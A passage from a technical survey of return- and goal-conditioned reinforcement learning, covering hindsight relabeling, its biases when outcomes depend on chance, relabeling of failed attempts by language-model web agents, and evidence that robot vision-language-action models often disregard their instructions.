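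The evidence is less clear on the mixed-quality HalfCheetah recordings. Chen and colleagues saw an almost perfect match, and Tanaka and colleagues measured an error of only 7.2 for Decision Transformer, but Yang and Zhang measured 30.9. The difference probably comes from the range of scores requested. Tanaka and colleagues requested only scores that were common in the recordings, while Yang and Zhang seem to have requested everything up to an expert's score of 100. Decision Transformer's best score on these recordings is about 37. If it met every request up to 37 and scored 37 on all higher ones, its error would still be about 29. An error of 30.9 is therefore compatible with quite good control within the range the model can reach. The return-aligned model had an error of 50.2 in the same test, perhaps because it responds more strongly to requests far outside the range of its recordings.

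### More skill, less control

Some variants combine Decision Transformer with a Q-function. QT and QCS, which Yang and Zhang tested, push the network towards actions with high Q-values during training. This raises the best score, but the push is the same whatever return the user requests, so the model drifts towards the best available action even when the user requests a low one.

Yang and Zhang's own method, Q-Align DT, uses the Q-function only to check the order of the model's answers. During training, a program raises or lowers the requested return by a random amount and compares the Q-values of the two predicted actions. Suppose a request for 50 produces an action worth 48 and a request for 60 produces one worth 45. The order is wrong, so the network gets a penalty proportional to the difference of 3. If the second action is worth more than the first, there is no penalty, however large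 or small the gap. These are averages over nine D4RL data sets:

| Method | Score when asked for a high return | Error in following requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76 | 21.4 |
| QT | 90 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90 | 32.8 |
| Q-Align DT | 95 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS are more skilled than Decision Transformer but harder to set to a chosen score. Q-Align DT has both the highest scores and the smallest error, so QT and QCS lose control because of how they are trained, not because they are more skilled. Part of Q-Align DT's smaller error comes from its higher scores, since a model that can reach 95 can meet more of the requests. Q-Align DT's error on the mixed HalfCheetah recordings is still 17.8.

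The same model gives a borderline case between a return and a goal. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, so requesting a higher return produces faster running. Yang and Zhang used this to make the body run at particular speeds, a task the model had never trained on. They converted each target speed into a return by simple interpolation and changed nothing else. Q-Align DT scored −142.3 and Decision Transformer scored −764.6, where 0 would be perfect tracking. A method trained on the speed task, with short expert examples to guide it, scored −38.6.

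A user who enters a return to get a certain speed is choosing a goal, at least in everyday terms. This works because the reward happens to measure mostly speed. A return near zero fits standing still and hopping on the spot almost equally well, so the user can't choose between them by setting the return.

### A robot with a quality label

In the systems so far, the user can set either the goal or the level of performance. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that has an input for each. It is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso" and produces movements. A second piece of text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", follows the instruction and sets the level of performance. The training method, RECAP, descends from the advantage-conditioned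 policies of Kumar and colleagues.

The reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty if the attempt fails, so the value of a situation is roughly minus the number of steps left. A separate network learns to estimate this value from the images and the instruction. Suppose it estimates 100 steps to go, and 50 steps later it estimates 30. The robot has used 50 steps to do 70 steps' worth of work, so the advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20. An action gets the positive label if its advantage is above a threshold set for the task, or if it is a correction by a human operator. The robot learns from all the data, good and bad, with the labels attached, and receives the positive label when it carries out tasks after training.

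Amin and colleagues let the robot practice in the real world, labeled the new attempts and trained it again. This more than doubled its successes per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved its failure rate. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier version often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. Two standard ways of learning from the same data did much worse on a laundry task. Newer work still refers to the method; *ExToken* (2026), for example, highlights the method's ability to learn from suboptimal attempts.

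The gains from practice involve new weights as well as the label. Amin and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately for each task, so the results do not show that one robot is equally good at espresso and laundry. The results also come from runs with the positive label, not from switching labels.

The label's meaning also depends on the instruction. The same gripper movement may help fold a shirt in one task and spill a cup of coffee in another, so the network that assigns the labels has to receive the task as well. Even in a model with separate inputs for goal and quality, quality can only be judged relative to the task.

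## A sure payoff or a lucky one: when conditioning on outcomes fails

Hindsight relabeling treats whatever happened in an episode as something the agent knows how to cause. This is reasonable for an arm in a simulator where the same push always moves the box the same distance, but much less so when the outcome depends partly on chance. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) give a small example in which a return-conditioned policy chooses badly however much data it has.

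### A gamble that pays one time in ten

An agent makes a single choice between two actions. The safe action always pays 0.9. The gamble pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.1 on average. Suppose there are 1,000 recorded episodes, half with each action, and the gamble paid off exactly as often as expected:

| | Paid 0 | Paid 0.9 | Paid 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0 | 500 | 0 |
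| Gamble | 450 | 0 | 50 |

A return-conditioned policy learns which actions preceded the requested return. By Bayes' rule, if β(a | s) is how often the recorded agent chose action a and g is the return, the policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

For a request of 1, the gamble gets probability 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1, and the safe action gets 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0. The agent therefore gambles every time and earns 0.1 on average. More episodes would not help, because the proportions in the table would stay the same. If the user requests 0.9 instead, the agent chooses the safe action with the same weights and earns 0.9, nine times as much. Users would naturally request 1, because it is the highest return in the recordings and the label doesn't show that it came from luck.

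In another of their examples, no requested return makes the policy reliably choose the better action. The strong action pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the weak action pays 1 with probability 0.1, but the recorded agent chose the weak action nine times out of ten. In 1,000 episodes, it won 90 times with each action. A policy asked for a return of 1 therefore picks each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average, when it could earn 0.9. The only other recorded return is 0, and a policy asked for 0 almost always picks the weak action.

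The policy still beats the recorded agent, which earned 0.18, but its performance depends on how often that agent chose each action. If the agent had chosen the two actions equally often, a request for 1 would have produced the better action 90 percent of the time and earned 0.82. Q-learning doesn't have this problem, because it estimates the average reward of each action. With enough recordings, it gets 0.9 for the better action and 0.1 for the worse one in both examples.

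### When the agent delivers what the user requests

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of the request. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let f(s) be the return that the user requests in state s, and J(π_f) the average return that the policy then obtains. With unlimited data, the shortfall satisfies

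$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(s_1)\big] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2,$$

provided that three assumptions hold:

- *Return coverage*: from every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes obtained the requested return.
- *Near-determinism*: for every state and action, the reward and the next state differ from their usual values with probability at most ε. The starting state may still be random.
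- *Consistency*: after each step, the request falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in Decision Transformer.

If the environment has no randomness after the start, ε and the right-hand side are both 0. The agent then achieves whatever return the user requests, as long as that return occurs in the recordings from every starting state. A user who requests the best achievable return gets an optimal policy.

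With some randomness, the bound depends on how common the requested return is. Chance events disturb at most a fraction εH of all episodes, but if only a fraction α obtained the requested return, lucky episodes could make up as much as εH/α of those. In the first example, lucky wins are 5 percent of all episodes but 100 percent of the episodes that had a return of 1.

Suppose an episode has 10 steps, the highest possible return is 10, and ε is 0.0001. If a tenth of the recordings obtained the requested return, the shortfall is at most 0.12. If only one in a thousand did, the bound is 10.02, which is more than the highest possible return and so guarantees nothing. Very high returns are usually rare, so the guarantee is weakest for the highest requested returns.

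The scores that made Decision Transformer popular barely measure this weakness, because the Atari games and simulated bodies in the usual tests are deterministic or nearly so (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022, *You Can't Count on Luck*).

### Good episodes can be too rare to record

Return coverage can fail even in a deterministic environment. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the agent first chooses between what amount to two rooms, a rich one where each button press pays 1 and a poor one where each press pays 0.5. The recorded agent presses with probability 0.1 in the rich room and 0.5 in the poor room, and it stops earning the first time it fails to press.

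To earn 3, the agent has to press three times in a row in the rich room, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001, or six times in a row in the poor room, which has probability 0.5⁶ = 0.0156. Recordings that earned 3 therefore come from the poor room about 16 times as often, so a request for 3 usually sends the agent to the poor room. The user can send the agent to the rich room only by requesting more than H/2, the most that the poor room can pay. But an episode that earns more than that has probability at most 10^(−H/2). With 20 steps, it would take about ten billion recordings to expect one. Q-learning needs only examples of the individual steps, and the recorded agent pressed the button in the rich room one time in ten.

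The researchers saw a similar effect in a simulation. A point moved around a plane, earning 1 for each step in a central goal region and −1 for each step in a ring around it. The recordings were random walks that drifted towards the top right. A walk that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring than in the goal, so positive totals were very rare, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to get a positive total. When the reward faded gradually with distance from the goal, the same methods did well.

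### Joining parts of different episodes

Researchers call it *stitching* when an agent combines parts of several episodes into a route that no single episode contains. Suppose a robot has to get from the bedroom to its charger by way of the hall. In some recordings it starts in the bedroom and goes equally often to the hall or a cupboard. When it reaches the hall in these recordings, it always takes the wrong door. In others it starts in the kitchen, goes to the hall and takes the door to the charger. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 1.

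Q-learning handles this easily. The kitchen episodes show that the hall is worth 1, so going from the bedroom to the hall must be good. A return-conditioned policy can't use the kitchen episodes this way. Every episode that began in the bedroom earned 0, so the policy has nothing to imitate for a request of 1. If the user requests 0, the robot goes to the hall half the time and, with the request still at 0, takes the wrong door there. Even if somebody raised the request to 1 whenever the robot reached the hall, it would reach the charger only half the time. Decision Transformer would do worse, because its input includes the robot's earlier steps, and no episode that began in the bedroom went through the right door.

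Brandfonbrener and colleagues built this situation in a simulated maze. Decision Transformer failed completely. The simpler network from *RvS*, which receives only the current state and the request, nearly matched the Q-learning methods, apparently because the recorded behavior happened to lead it to the right place. When the researchers added episodes that began at the same start but went in the wrong direction, the simpler network failed too.

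Networks trained on whole episodes can still stitch in some cases. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) tested goal-conditioned agents on tasks in which they had to move more objects than in training. Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the outcomes of whole episodes without bootstrapping, often performed about as well as methods that bootstrap, and larger networks improved both. This fits the behavior of the 64-layer contrastive agent, which combined short trips it had practiced into longer ones. However, this kind of stitching depends on the network generalizing, which the training objective does not guarantee.

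### Imitating goals reached by accident

Luck causes the same problem when the label is a place instead of a return. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) removed the Q-network from hindsight relabeling and had the agent imitate its own relabeled episodes. After the agent attempts a goal, a program pairs each state in the episode with every later one and treats each pair as a demonstration of how to get from the first state to the second. A 50-step episode yields 1,225 demonstrations. The network learns to predict the actions in these demonstrations, the agent collects new episodes with the updated network, and the cycle repeats.

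On five simulated tasks, this method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, generally did as well as or better than two standard algorithms, one of which was TD3 with hindsight replay. Success means being at the goal when the episode ends, so detours aren't penalized. Under that definition, Ghosh and colleagues prove that perfect imitation gives the best possible policy if the dynamics are deterministic and the recorded behavior sometimes tries every action. For random environments, they prove only that imitation raises a lower bound on performance, and that bound can rise while performance falls.

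Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) showed in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that this can really happen. One of their examples has three goals and three actions, and a reduced version with two of each is enough to see the problem. Action A reaches goal 1 with probability 0.7 and goal 2 with probability 0.3. Action B reaches goal 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise reaches neither. Suppose the agent starts out behaving perfectly, with A for goal 1 and B for goal 2, and attempts each goal 1,000 times. The attempts at goal 2 succeed 400 times, but the attempts at goal 1 also end at goal 2 by accident 300 times. After relabeling, 3 in 7 of the demonstrations for goal 2 show action A. If the agent imitates them and repeats the process, it gets steadily worse at goal 2:

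| Round of training | How often it chooses B for goal 2 | Success at goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 40% |
| 1 | 57% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 35% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 22% | 32.2% |
| After many rounds | almost never | 30% |

Eysenbach and colleagues explain the decline by splitting the method into two steps. Relabeling first averages the agent's behavior over all the goals it was pursuing, then gives more weight to the actions that tend to achieve each goal. The reweighting improves the policy, but the averaging can make it worse by a larger amount. Averaging does little harm if the goals take the agent through different states or call for similar actions. In a navigation task with two goals, they requested one goal nine times as often as the other. The agent learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one, because most of the behavior it averaged was aimed at the common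 goal.

Their remedy is to divide out the average. A second network, π_N(a | s), learns the average behavior without seeing the goal, and the new policy is

$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s, g) \propto \frac{\pi(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}\, \beta(a \mid s, g),$$

where π is the imitating network and β(a | s, g) is the agent's previous policy for goal g. In the first round of the example, the agent chose A and B equally often overall. The ratio for goal 2 is therefore 0.57/0.5 = 1.14 for B and 0.43/0.5 = 0.86 for A, in the same proportion as the true chances of 0.4 and 0.3. The agent had always chosen B for goal 2, so after multiplying by β it still does. An agent that had begun by mixing the two actions equally for goal 2 would choose B 57 percent of the time after one round, 64 percent after two, and almost always in the end.

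On Ghosh and colleagues' tasks, this correction produced a median improvement of only 3 percent. The improvement was 149 percent when the researchers skewed the mix of actions and 62 percent when they skewed the mix of goals. Perhaps the original tasks were easy for imitation because their goals and actions were so evenly distributed. A household robot would probably get some requests far more often than others.

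### A button that moves the robot at random

Hindsight experience replay still trains a Q-network, which should average over lucky and unlucky outcomes, but relabeling can bias it. Plappert and colleagues had noted this risk, and *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves that the bias can occur by giving the agent an extra action that sends it to a random state and freezes it there.

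In the five-cell corridor, this could be a button that moves the robot to any of the five cells with equal probability. For any goal, pressing it is worth 0.2, since the robot lands on the goal one time in five. Suppose the robot presses it 100 times, with each cell as the requested goal equally often, and the program adds four substitute goals to every press:

- 20 presses land on cell 5. Each adds four records with cell 5 as the goal, so there are 80 relabeled records, all successes.
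- 20 presses had cell 5 as their original goal, and 4 of them landed there.

Together these make 100 records with cell 5 as the goal, 84 of them successes, so the network learns a value of 0.84 for the button. The walk from cell 1 to cell 5 takes four steps and is worth 0.729. A robot in cell 1 therefore presses the button, and four times out of five it ends up frozen in the wrong cell. Blier and Ollivier show that hindsight replay overrates such an action for every goal, from every state in which the agent can still move. In their test, the agent learned to choose such an action every time.

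Relabeling seemed safe because the world responds to an action in the same way whatever the goal. The corridor still does, but in the records for goal 5, the button leads to cell 5 far more often than it does in the corridor, because the program chose the goal after seeing where the robot landed. In a deterministic environment, the robot could only have landed in one place, so choosing the goal afterwards can't favor lucky outcomes. Blier and Ollivier prove that hindsight replay is unbiased in such environments, provided every goal is reachable from every state. The results with simulated arms are therefore not in doubt, and some later work, such as Wu and Chen's *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2023), avoids the problem by studying only deterministic environments.

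The bias can be corrected. Blier and Ollivier use the place the agent reached only to calculate the reward for being there, and draw the goal for the rest of the update independently of what happened. This makes their estimates right on average, but the estimates vary more, and the method is less efficient than ordinary hindsight replay in deterministic environments. *USHER* (2022) keeps the relabeled goals and uses importance sampling, which reweights the records to compensate for how the program selected them. It achieved higher success rates than hindsight replay in several environments with random outcomes.

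### Replacing the outcome with an average

Paster and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy trained by imitation can consistently achieve a requested outcome if and only if the outcome carries no information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. A return of 1 in the opening example fails this test because it reveals that the gamble succeeded.

Their method, ESPER, replaces each return with an average that passes the test. It has three stages:

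1. A network sorts the recorded episodes into groups. Its training favors groups that help to predict the agent's actions, and penalizes groups that help another network to predict the environment's next state.
2. A further network estimates the average return of each group.
3. A return-conditioned policy trains in the ordinary way, with the group's average as the label.

In the opening example, the groups would be the safe episodes and the gambles, with labels of 0.9 and 0.1. The highest request is then 0.9, which leads to the safe action. The same grouping also works for the example that no request could fix, because every episode with the strong action gets the label 0.9, whether it ended in a win or a loss.

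Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks with random outcomes. In the gambling task, one action always pays 1, and the other two have losses that outweigh their wins. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it fails to block the rightmost column 20 percent of the time, and half the recordings come from a player who only ever stacks pieces there. In the number puzzle 2048, new tiles appear in random places. These are the best average returns of each method, where 1 is the maximum:

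| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives inconsistent scores for Decision Transformer in Connect Four. The lower one, given in its text, seems more likely. There, the model could not get above 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60 percent of games. A simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24. In 2048, as the theory predicts, the return-conditioned agent did not improve with 20 times as much data, whereas ESPER came closer to the requested returns.

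ESPER needs a fairly good model of the environment's dynamics, because its grouping depends on predicting what comes next. It also trains two networks against each other, which can be unstable, and different training runs may produce different groups. Its scores were close to Decision Transformer's on ordinary deterministic tasks. Paster and colleagues did not test goals such as images, for which an average may not be meaningful.

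### Asking for the best return seen from each state

Another line of work deals with stitching. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) drop the consistency assumption. At every step, their method requests the highest return that any recorded episode collected from the current state onward. In the bedroom example, the request is 0 in the bedroom and 1 in the hall, so the robot takes the right door whenever it reaches the hall. It still goes to the cupboard half the time, because the bedroom episodes don't show that the hall is any better. A version that looks several steps ahead can fix this, and Liu and colleagues prove that with enough steps it finds the best policy the recordings support.

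The one-step method averaged 67 over nine D4RL data sets when built on the network from *RvS*. The original network averaged between 55 and 58, depending on which of three fixed returns the researchers requested. With Decision Transformer, the average rose only from 75 to 76. All versions built on the *RvS* network succeeded less than 1 percent of the time in the medium-sized ant mazes.

The method also has a setting for how close the requested return should be to the best recorded one, and the right value depends on the data. In a simple maze where 10 percent of the recordings reached the goal, 0.95 worked and 0.85 failed. When only 1 percent did, the setting had to be 0.99.

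Requesting the best recorded return does not correct for luck. In the opening example that return is 1, so the method gambles and earns 0.1, while a fixed request for 0.9 would have earned 0.9. Liu and colleagues' proof that their rule does at least as well as a fixed request therefore can't hold in general when outcomes are random. ESPER accounts for luck, but averaging over groups does not by itself join parts of different episodes. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) goes further towards Q-learning by training the network to maximize the probability of reaching the goal as well as to imitate.

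### How the request affects competence

For an agent trained to imitate relabeled outcomes, changing the request can also change how well the agent performs. In the opening example, the same weights are competent when the user requests 0.9 but almost useless when the user requests 1. In Eysenbach and colleagues' navigation task, the agent performed worse at one goal because it had mostly practiced another.

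These failures are evidence that this way of training doesn't separate skill from goals in practice, but they don't show that the two are inseparable in general. Q-learning learns the correct choice from the same recordings of the gamble, and dividing out the average behavior restores the neglected goal. Both remedies estimate how good an action is for a goal, which plain imitation doesn't do.

An agent can't fulfill some requests, however it is trained. ESPER's agent for 2048 can be set to win anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent of its games, but a user can't make it win a particular game, because that also depends on where the tiles appear.

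## Language and robot models that receive the goal in words

When a robot arm fails to move a box to its target, a program can relabel the attempt by making the box's final position the goal. A failed attempt at a request like "find me a vegan restaurant that is open late" can't be relabeled this way, because something has to describe what the agent did as a task. Language models can write such descriptions, and researchers have used them to relabel the failures of web agents and of robots that take instructions in English. This doesn't show that the trained agents act on the words they receive, and the evidence from robots is mostly negative.

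### Rewriting the request to fit the attempt

Number puzzles are easy to relabel. Suppose a language model has to make 24 from 3, 5 and 7, and it answers 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. If a program changes "24" to "26" in the puzzle, the answer becomes correct, which a calculator can confirm.

Most requests have no calculator. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, relabeled attempts by language-model agents that use websites and online tools. One agent had to find a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that opens after 9 pm on Sundays and has a vegan menu. It found no starred one, but did find a highly rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, along with its opening hours. The method processes such a failure in four stages:

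1. A detector sorts the failure by type, such as an incomplete task, a broken constraint or a crashed tool. It discards attempts that contain nothing usable and those with major errors, such as invented observations.
2. A language model lists what the agent achieved, using only facts in the record.
3. One model, GPT-4o-mini, writes a new request that the attempt satisfies. The request has to sound like something a user would ask and be about as complex as the original. A different model, Qwen2.5-72B, then checks the attempt against the new request. If either model has too little confidence in the match, the first one tries again, up to three times in all.
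4. A program turns the accepted pairs into training data.

In the example, the new request was for the highest-rated Italian restaurant in the city that serves vegan dishes, along with its rating and hours.

The last stage uses each pair twice. First, the model learns to produce the attempt in response to the new request. Second, it learns that the attempt fits the new request ĝ better than the original request g. Let Δ(g) be how much training has raised the log-probability of the attempt τ after request g. The training then minimizes

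$$-\,w \log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(\hat g) - \Delta(g)\big]\Big),$$

where σ is the function that turns a score into a probability, β is a constant and w is smaller for attempts with worse errors. The loss falls when the attempt becomes more likely after ĝ or less likely after g, so the model has to respond differently to the two requests. This is close to training for goal sensitivity directly, and leaving it out lowered success by 2.5 points in the tests below.

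Ding tested the method on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on websites such as a shop and a forum, and on ToolBench, where agents call online services. The training attempts came from a weak model, GPT-3.5, which failed often. On WebArena, Ding collected 3,000 failures and 500 successes on 612 of the tasks and kept the other 200 for testing. The method accepted about 71 percent of the failures, at a cost of $2.98 for all 3,000. These are the success rates, in percent, of a small model with 7 billion parameters:

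| Training data | WebArena | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 44.6 |
| Failures with their original requests | 13.9 | 54.8 |
| Successes only | 17.8 | 61.2 |
| Successes, plus a memory of useful workflows | 22.4 | 66.4 |
| AgentHER | 26.5 | 72.6 |

The gains over training on successes alone were similar for all four models Ding tried, between 7.6 and 11.4 points. The gains shrank when Ding repeated the cycle with new failures from the improved model, which reached 27.9 percent and then 28.2 percent on WebArena. The improved model's failures were also harder to relabel.

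Only part of the gain comes from matching requests to attempts. When Ding attached random requests to the failed attempts, the small model scored 20.4 percent on WebArena, compared with 17.8 percent when trained on successes alone. Presumably the model learned something about how websites work from the attempts even when the requests didn't match them.

### Wrong labels and easy ones

Three human raters judged 97.1 percent of the accepted WebArena labels valid. Without the confidence checks, 15 percent of the labels were wrong and success fell by 4.2 points. But one of Ding's examples of a good relabeling seems to contain a mistake. An agent had to list which of a user's open issues on a software project had gone 30 days without an update. The site returned 11 open issues. The agent filtered for recently updated ones, got 8, and reported that there were 8 open issues, none of them stale.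 It missed the three stale ones. The relabeled request was to list all the user's open issues with their labels and dates, and both models accepted it because the site had returned all 11. The agent's answer mentions only 8, so a model that imitates it may learn to leave issues out.

Labels can also be true but describe goals that are too easy. In the restaurant example, the new request no longer mentions the star or the late opening, so the attempt satisfies those conditions "vacuously", as the checking model's output put it. Dropping whatever the agent failed to do always produces a success. Ståhlberg and Geffner found the same problem with the sandwich puzzle, where relabeling removed the children whom the agent could no longer feed. The agent practices the easy part of the request, but not the condition that made it hard or telling the user that no such restaurant exists.

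In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues check their labels more strictly. They have a language model rewrite the task to fit a failed attempt, then run the agent again on the rewritten task. About half of the failures become passes. Each label requires an extra run, but because the new attempt responds to the new request, a lucky accident in the old one does little harm.

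Relabeling can also build skill at things nobody wanted. Suppose an agent is asked to tidy a folder and deletes half the files. If the attempt is relabeled "Delete half the files in this folder", training on it makes the agent better at deleting files. Ding's first stage discards catastrophic misuse of tools, which would probably catch this case but not milder ones. The extra skill does little harm if the agent deletes files only on request, so the risk depends largely on how reliably the agent follows requests.

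### Credit for single steps

Chakrabarti and Indurthi use hindsight without changing the goal. Their method, RELACE (2026), assigns credit to each step when a language agent takes up to 50 steps and gets a reward only at the end. After an attempt, a program adds the final outcome to the prompt for each step and measures how likely the model would have been to choose the same action had it known the outcome. The step's weight is the ratio of this probability to the original one, divided by the average ratio in the attempt.

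Suppose an agent puts a chilled apple on a table. Knowing the outcome raises the score for opening the fridge from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the score for looking at a shelf from 0.5 to 0.25. The ratios are 2 and 0.5. Dividing each by their average, 1.25, gives weights of 1.6 and 0.4, so the fridge step gets four times as much credit as the shelf step. The method then compares actions that different attempts took in the same situation.

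A model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on 96.35 percent of the text-based household tasks in ALFWorld and 79.43 percent of the shopping tasks in WebShop. Both figures are more than 5 points higher than those of GiGPO, which makes the same comparisons without hindsight weights. But the weights multiply the reward, so they have no effect on a failed attempt with a reward of 0 and, unlike relabeling, can't turn it into a success.

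### A robot that kept picking up the tape

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* applies relabeling to a vision-language-action model while the robot is still practicing. The standard algorithm, GRPO, runs the same instruction eight times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the robot learns nothing from them.

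Suppose the instruction is "close the microwave" and all eight attempts fail, but in two of them the robot pulls the door open. A model that interprets video receives one randomly chosen failure and writes an instruction for what the robot did. If that failure is one of the two and the model writes "pull the microwave door open", a second query scores all eight attempts against the new instruction. The average reward is now 0.25, so the two successes are 0.75 above it and the other six attempts are 0.25 below it.

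The researchers guard against invented labels by giving the video model a list of the objects in the scene and requiring it to look for evidence of contact, such as an object that tilts or a shadow that moves. If it finds none, it must answer "Nothing". The scoring query also allows the answer "unsure", which counts as 0.5. Removing the object list or either of these answers slowed learning.

The robot chose its actions in response to "close the microwave", but the update is for a different instruction, so it needs a correction. An exact correction takes the ratio of each action's probability under the new instruction to its probability under the old one, and multiplies these ratios over all the steps so far. The typical ratio at a single step was 0.94, and 0.94 multiplied by itself 440 times is about 10^(−12), so most attempts would have almost no effect on the update. The researchers therefore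 use only the ratio for the current step and accept a small bias.

In the microwave task, the robot never succeeded with GRPO alone, but with relabeling its success rate reached 60 percent by step 60 of training and 94 percent by the end. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups, leaving the attempts and rewards unchanged, success fell to 0 percent. On a wider set of simulated tasks, relabeling needed about a fifth as many attempts as GRPO to reach the same level. Imitating the relabeled attempts, as in goal-conditioned supervised learning, succeeded only 1.5 percent of the time on one set of tasks where the full method reached 29.1 percent.

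A real robot arm was told to put a green container in a bowl. It had learned nine other tasks from demonstrations and often picked up a roll of tape regardless of the instruction. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56 percent of the time with relabeling and 22 percent without. The relabeled attempts taught it to associate the word "tape" with picking up the tape, which probably helped it stop doing so when told to move the container. In the microwave task, the robot had often reached for a mug, but by the end of training it no longer did so when told to close the door. In these two tasks, training on relabeled attempts did not make the robot do the wrong task when told to do another.

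### Taking the instruction away

Other models behave like the robot with the tape. Many researchers test such models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. It has four main suites of ten tasks each, and leading models succeed more than 90 percent of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks are the training tasks with objects moved very slightly. When they replaced an instruction about salad dressing with a meaningless string of letters, the arm made nearly the same movements and still picked up the salad dressing. When they took the bottle away, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle had been.

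In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a blank instruction, and one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well as it had with the original instructions on a suite about picking up different objects. When they changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero because the models kept picking up the original object.

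Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured the effect of removing the instruction in all four suites. These are success rates in percent for OpenVLA-OFT and for π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence:

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, with instruction | Without | π0.5, with instruction | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6 | 83.2 | 98.8 | 68.2 |
| Object | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 56.6 |
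| Goal | 97.9 | 10.0 | 98.0 | 10.2 |
| Long | 94.5 | 85.0 | 92.4 | 71.6 |

In the Goal suite, by contrast, all the tasks take place in the same scene, so the picture doesn't reveal the task. Without the instruction, both models succeed almost exactly 10 percent of the time, the rate a robot would achieve by carrying out one of the ten tasks regardless of the request. With the instruction, they succeed about 98 percent of the time. The same models, trained in much the same way, therefore depend on the words when nothing else identifies the task and largely disregard them when the scene is enough.

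A robot model can have a high success rate even if it makes little use of its instructions. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) describes a model trained to follow Greek instructions that succeeded 84.6 percent of the time with correct instructions and 82.6 percent of the time when the researchers gave it deliberately wrong ones.

### Asking for the object next to it

A blank or meaningless instruction doesn't ask for anything else, so carrying on with the usual task may be a reasonable guess. Asking for a different object is a fairer test. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran it on four models in scenes with six objects each. The arm could reach every object, and the robots had learned to handle each one in some scene. This is how often, in percent, each arm went for the object in the new instruction and for the one it had learned to pick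 up in that scene:

| Model | Object named in the instruction | Original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| π0.5, real arm | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| GR00T N1.7, real arm | 4.2 | 94.2 |

Fang and colleagues got similar results with 50 new tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes. OpenVLA-OFT carried out the requested task 0.4 percent of the time and the task it had learned for the scene 78.6 percent of the time. For π0.5 the figures were 13.2 and 60.9 percent. In one set of scenes, they removed the object the robots had learned to pick up, and average success at the requested task rose from 20 to 40 percent. The robots therefore had some of the skill the new tasks needed, but tended to go for the familiar object instead.

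The instruction does reach the network. Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it identified the object named in the instruction with high accuracy. The models also respond to some changes in the text. In the Object suite, replacing the nouns in the instruction with random ones lowered π0.5's success rate only from 98.2 to 96.6 percent, but replacing the whole sentence with an unrelated one lowered it to 64.9 percent. Apparently π0.5 needs text that resembles a familiar command, but in these scenes the object named hardly matters.

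*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares a robot trained on one task per scene to a person showing the Stroop effect. People take much longer to name the ink color when the word "red" is printed in green, because reading is so practiced that the word comes to mind before the color. The robot has similarly had far more practice going from picture to action than from words to action.

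Fang and colleagues tried to strengthen the instruction without retraining the model. Their method computes the action twice, once with the instruction and once from the image alone, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{image}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{instruction}} - a_{\text{image}}).$$

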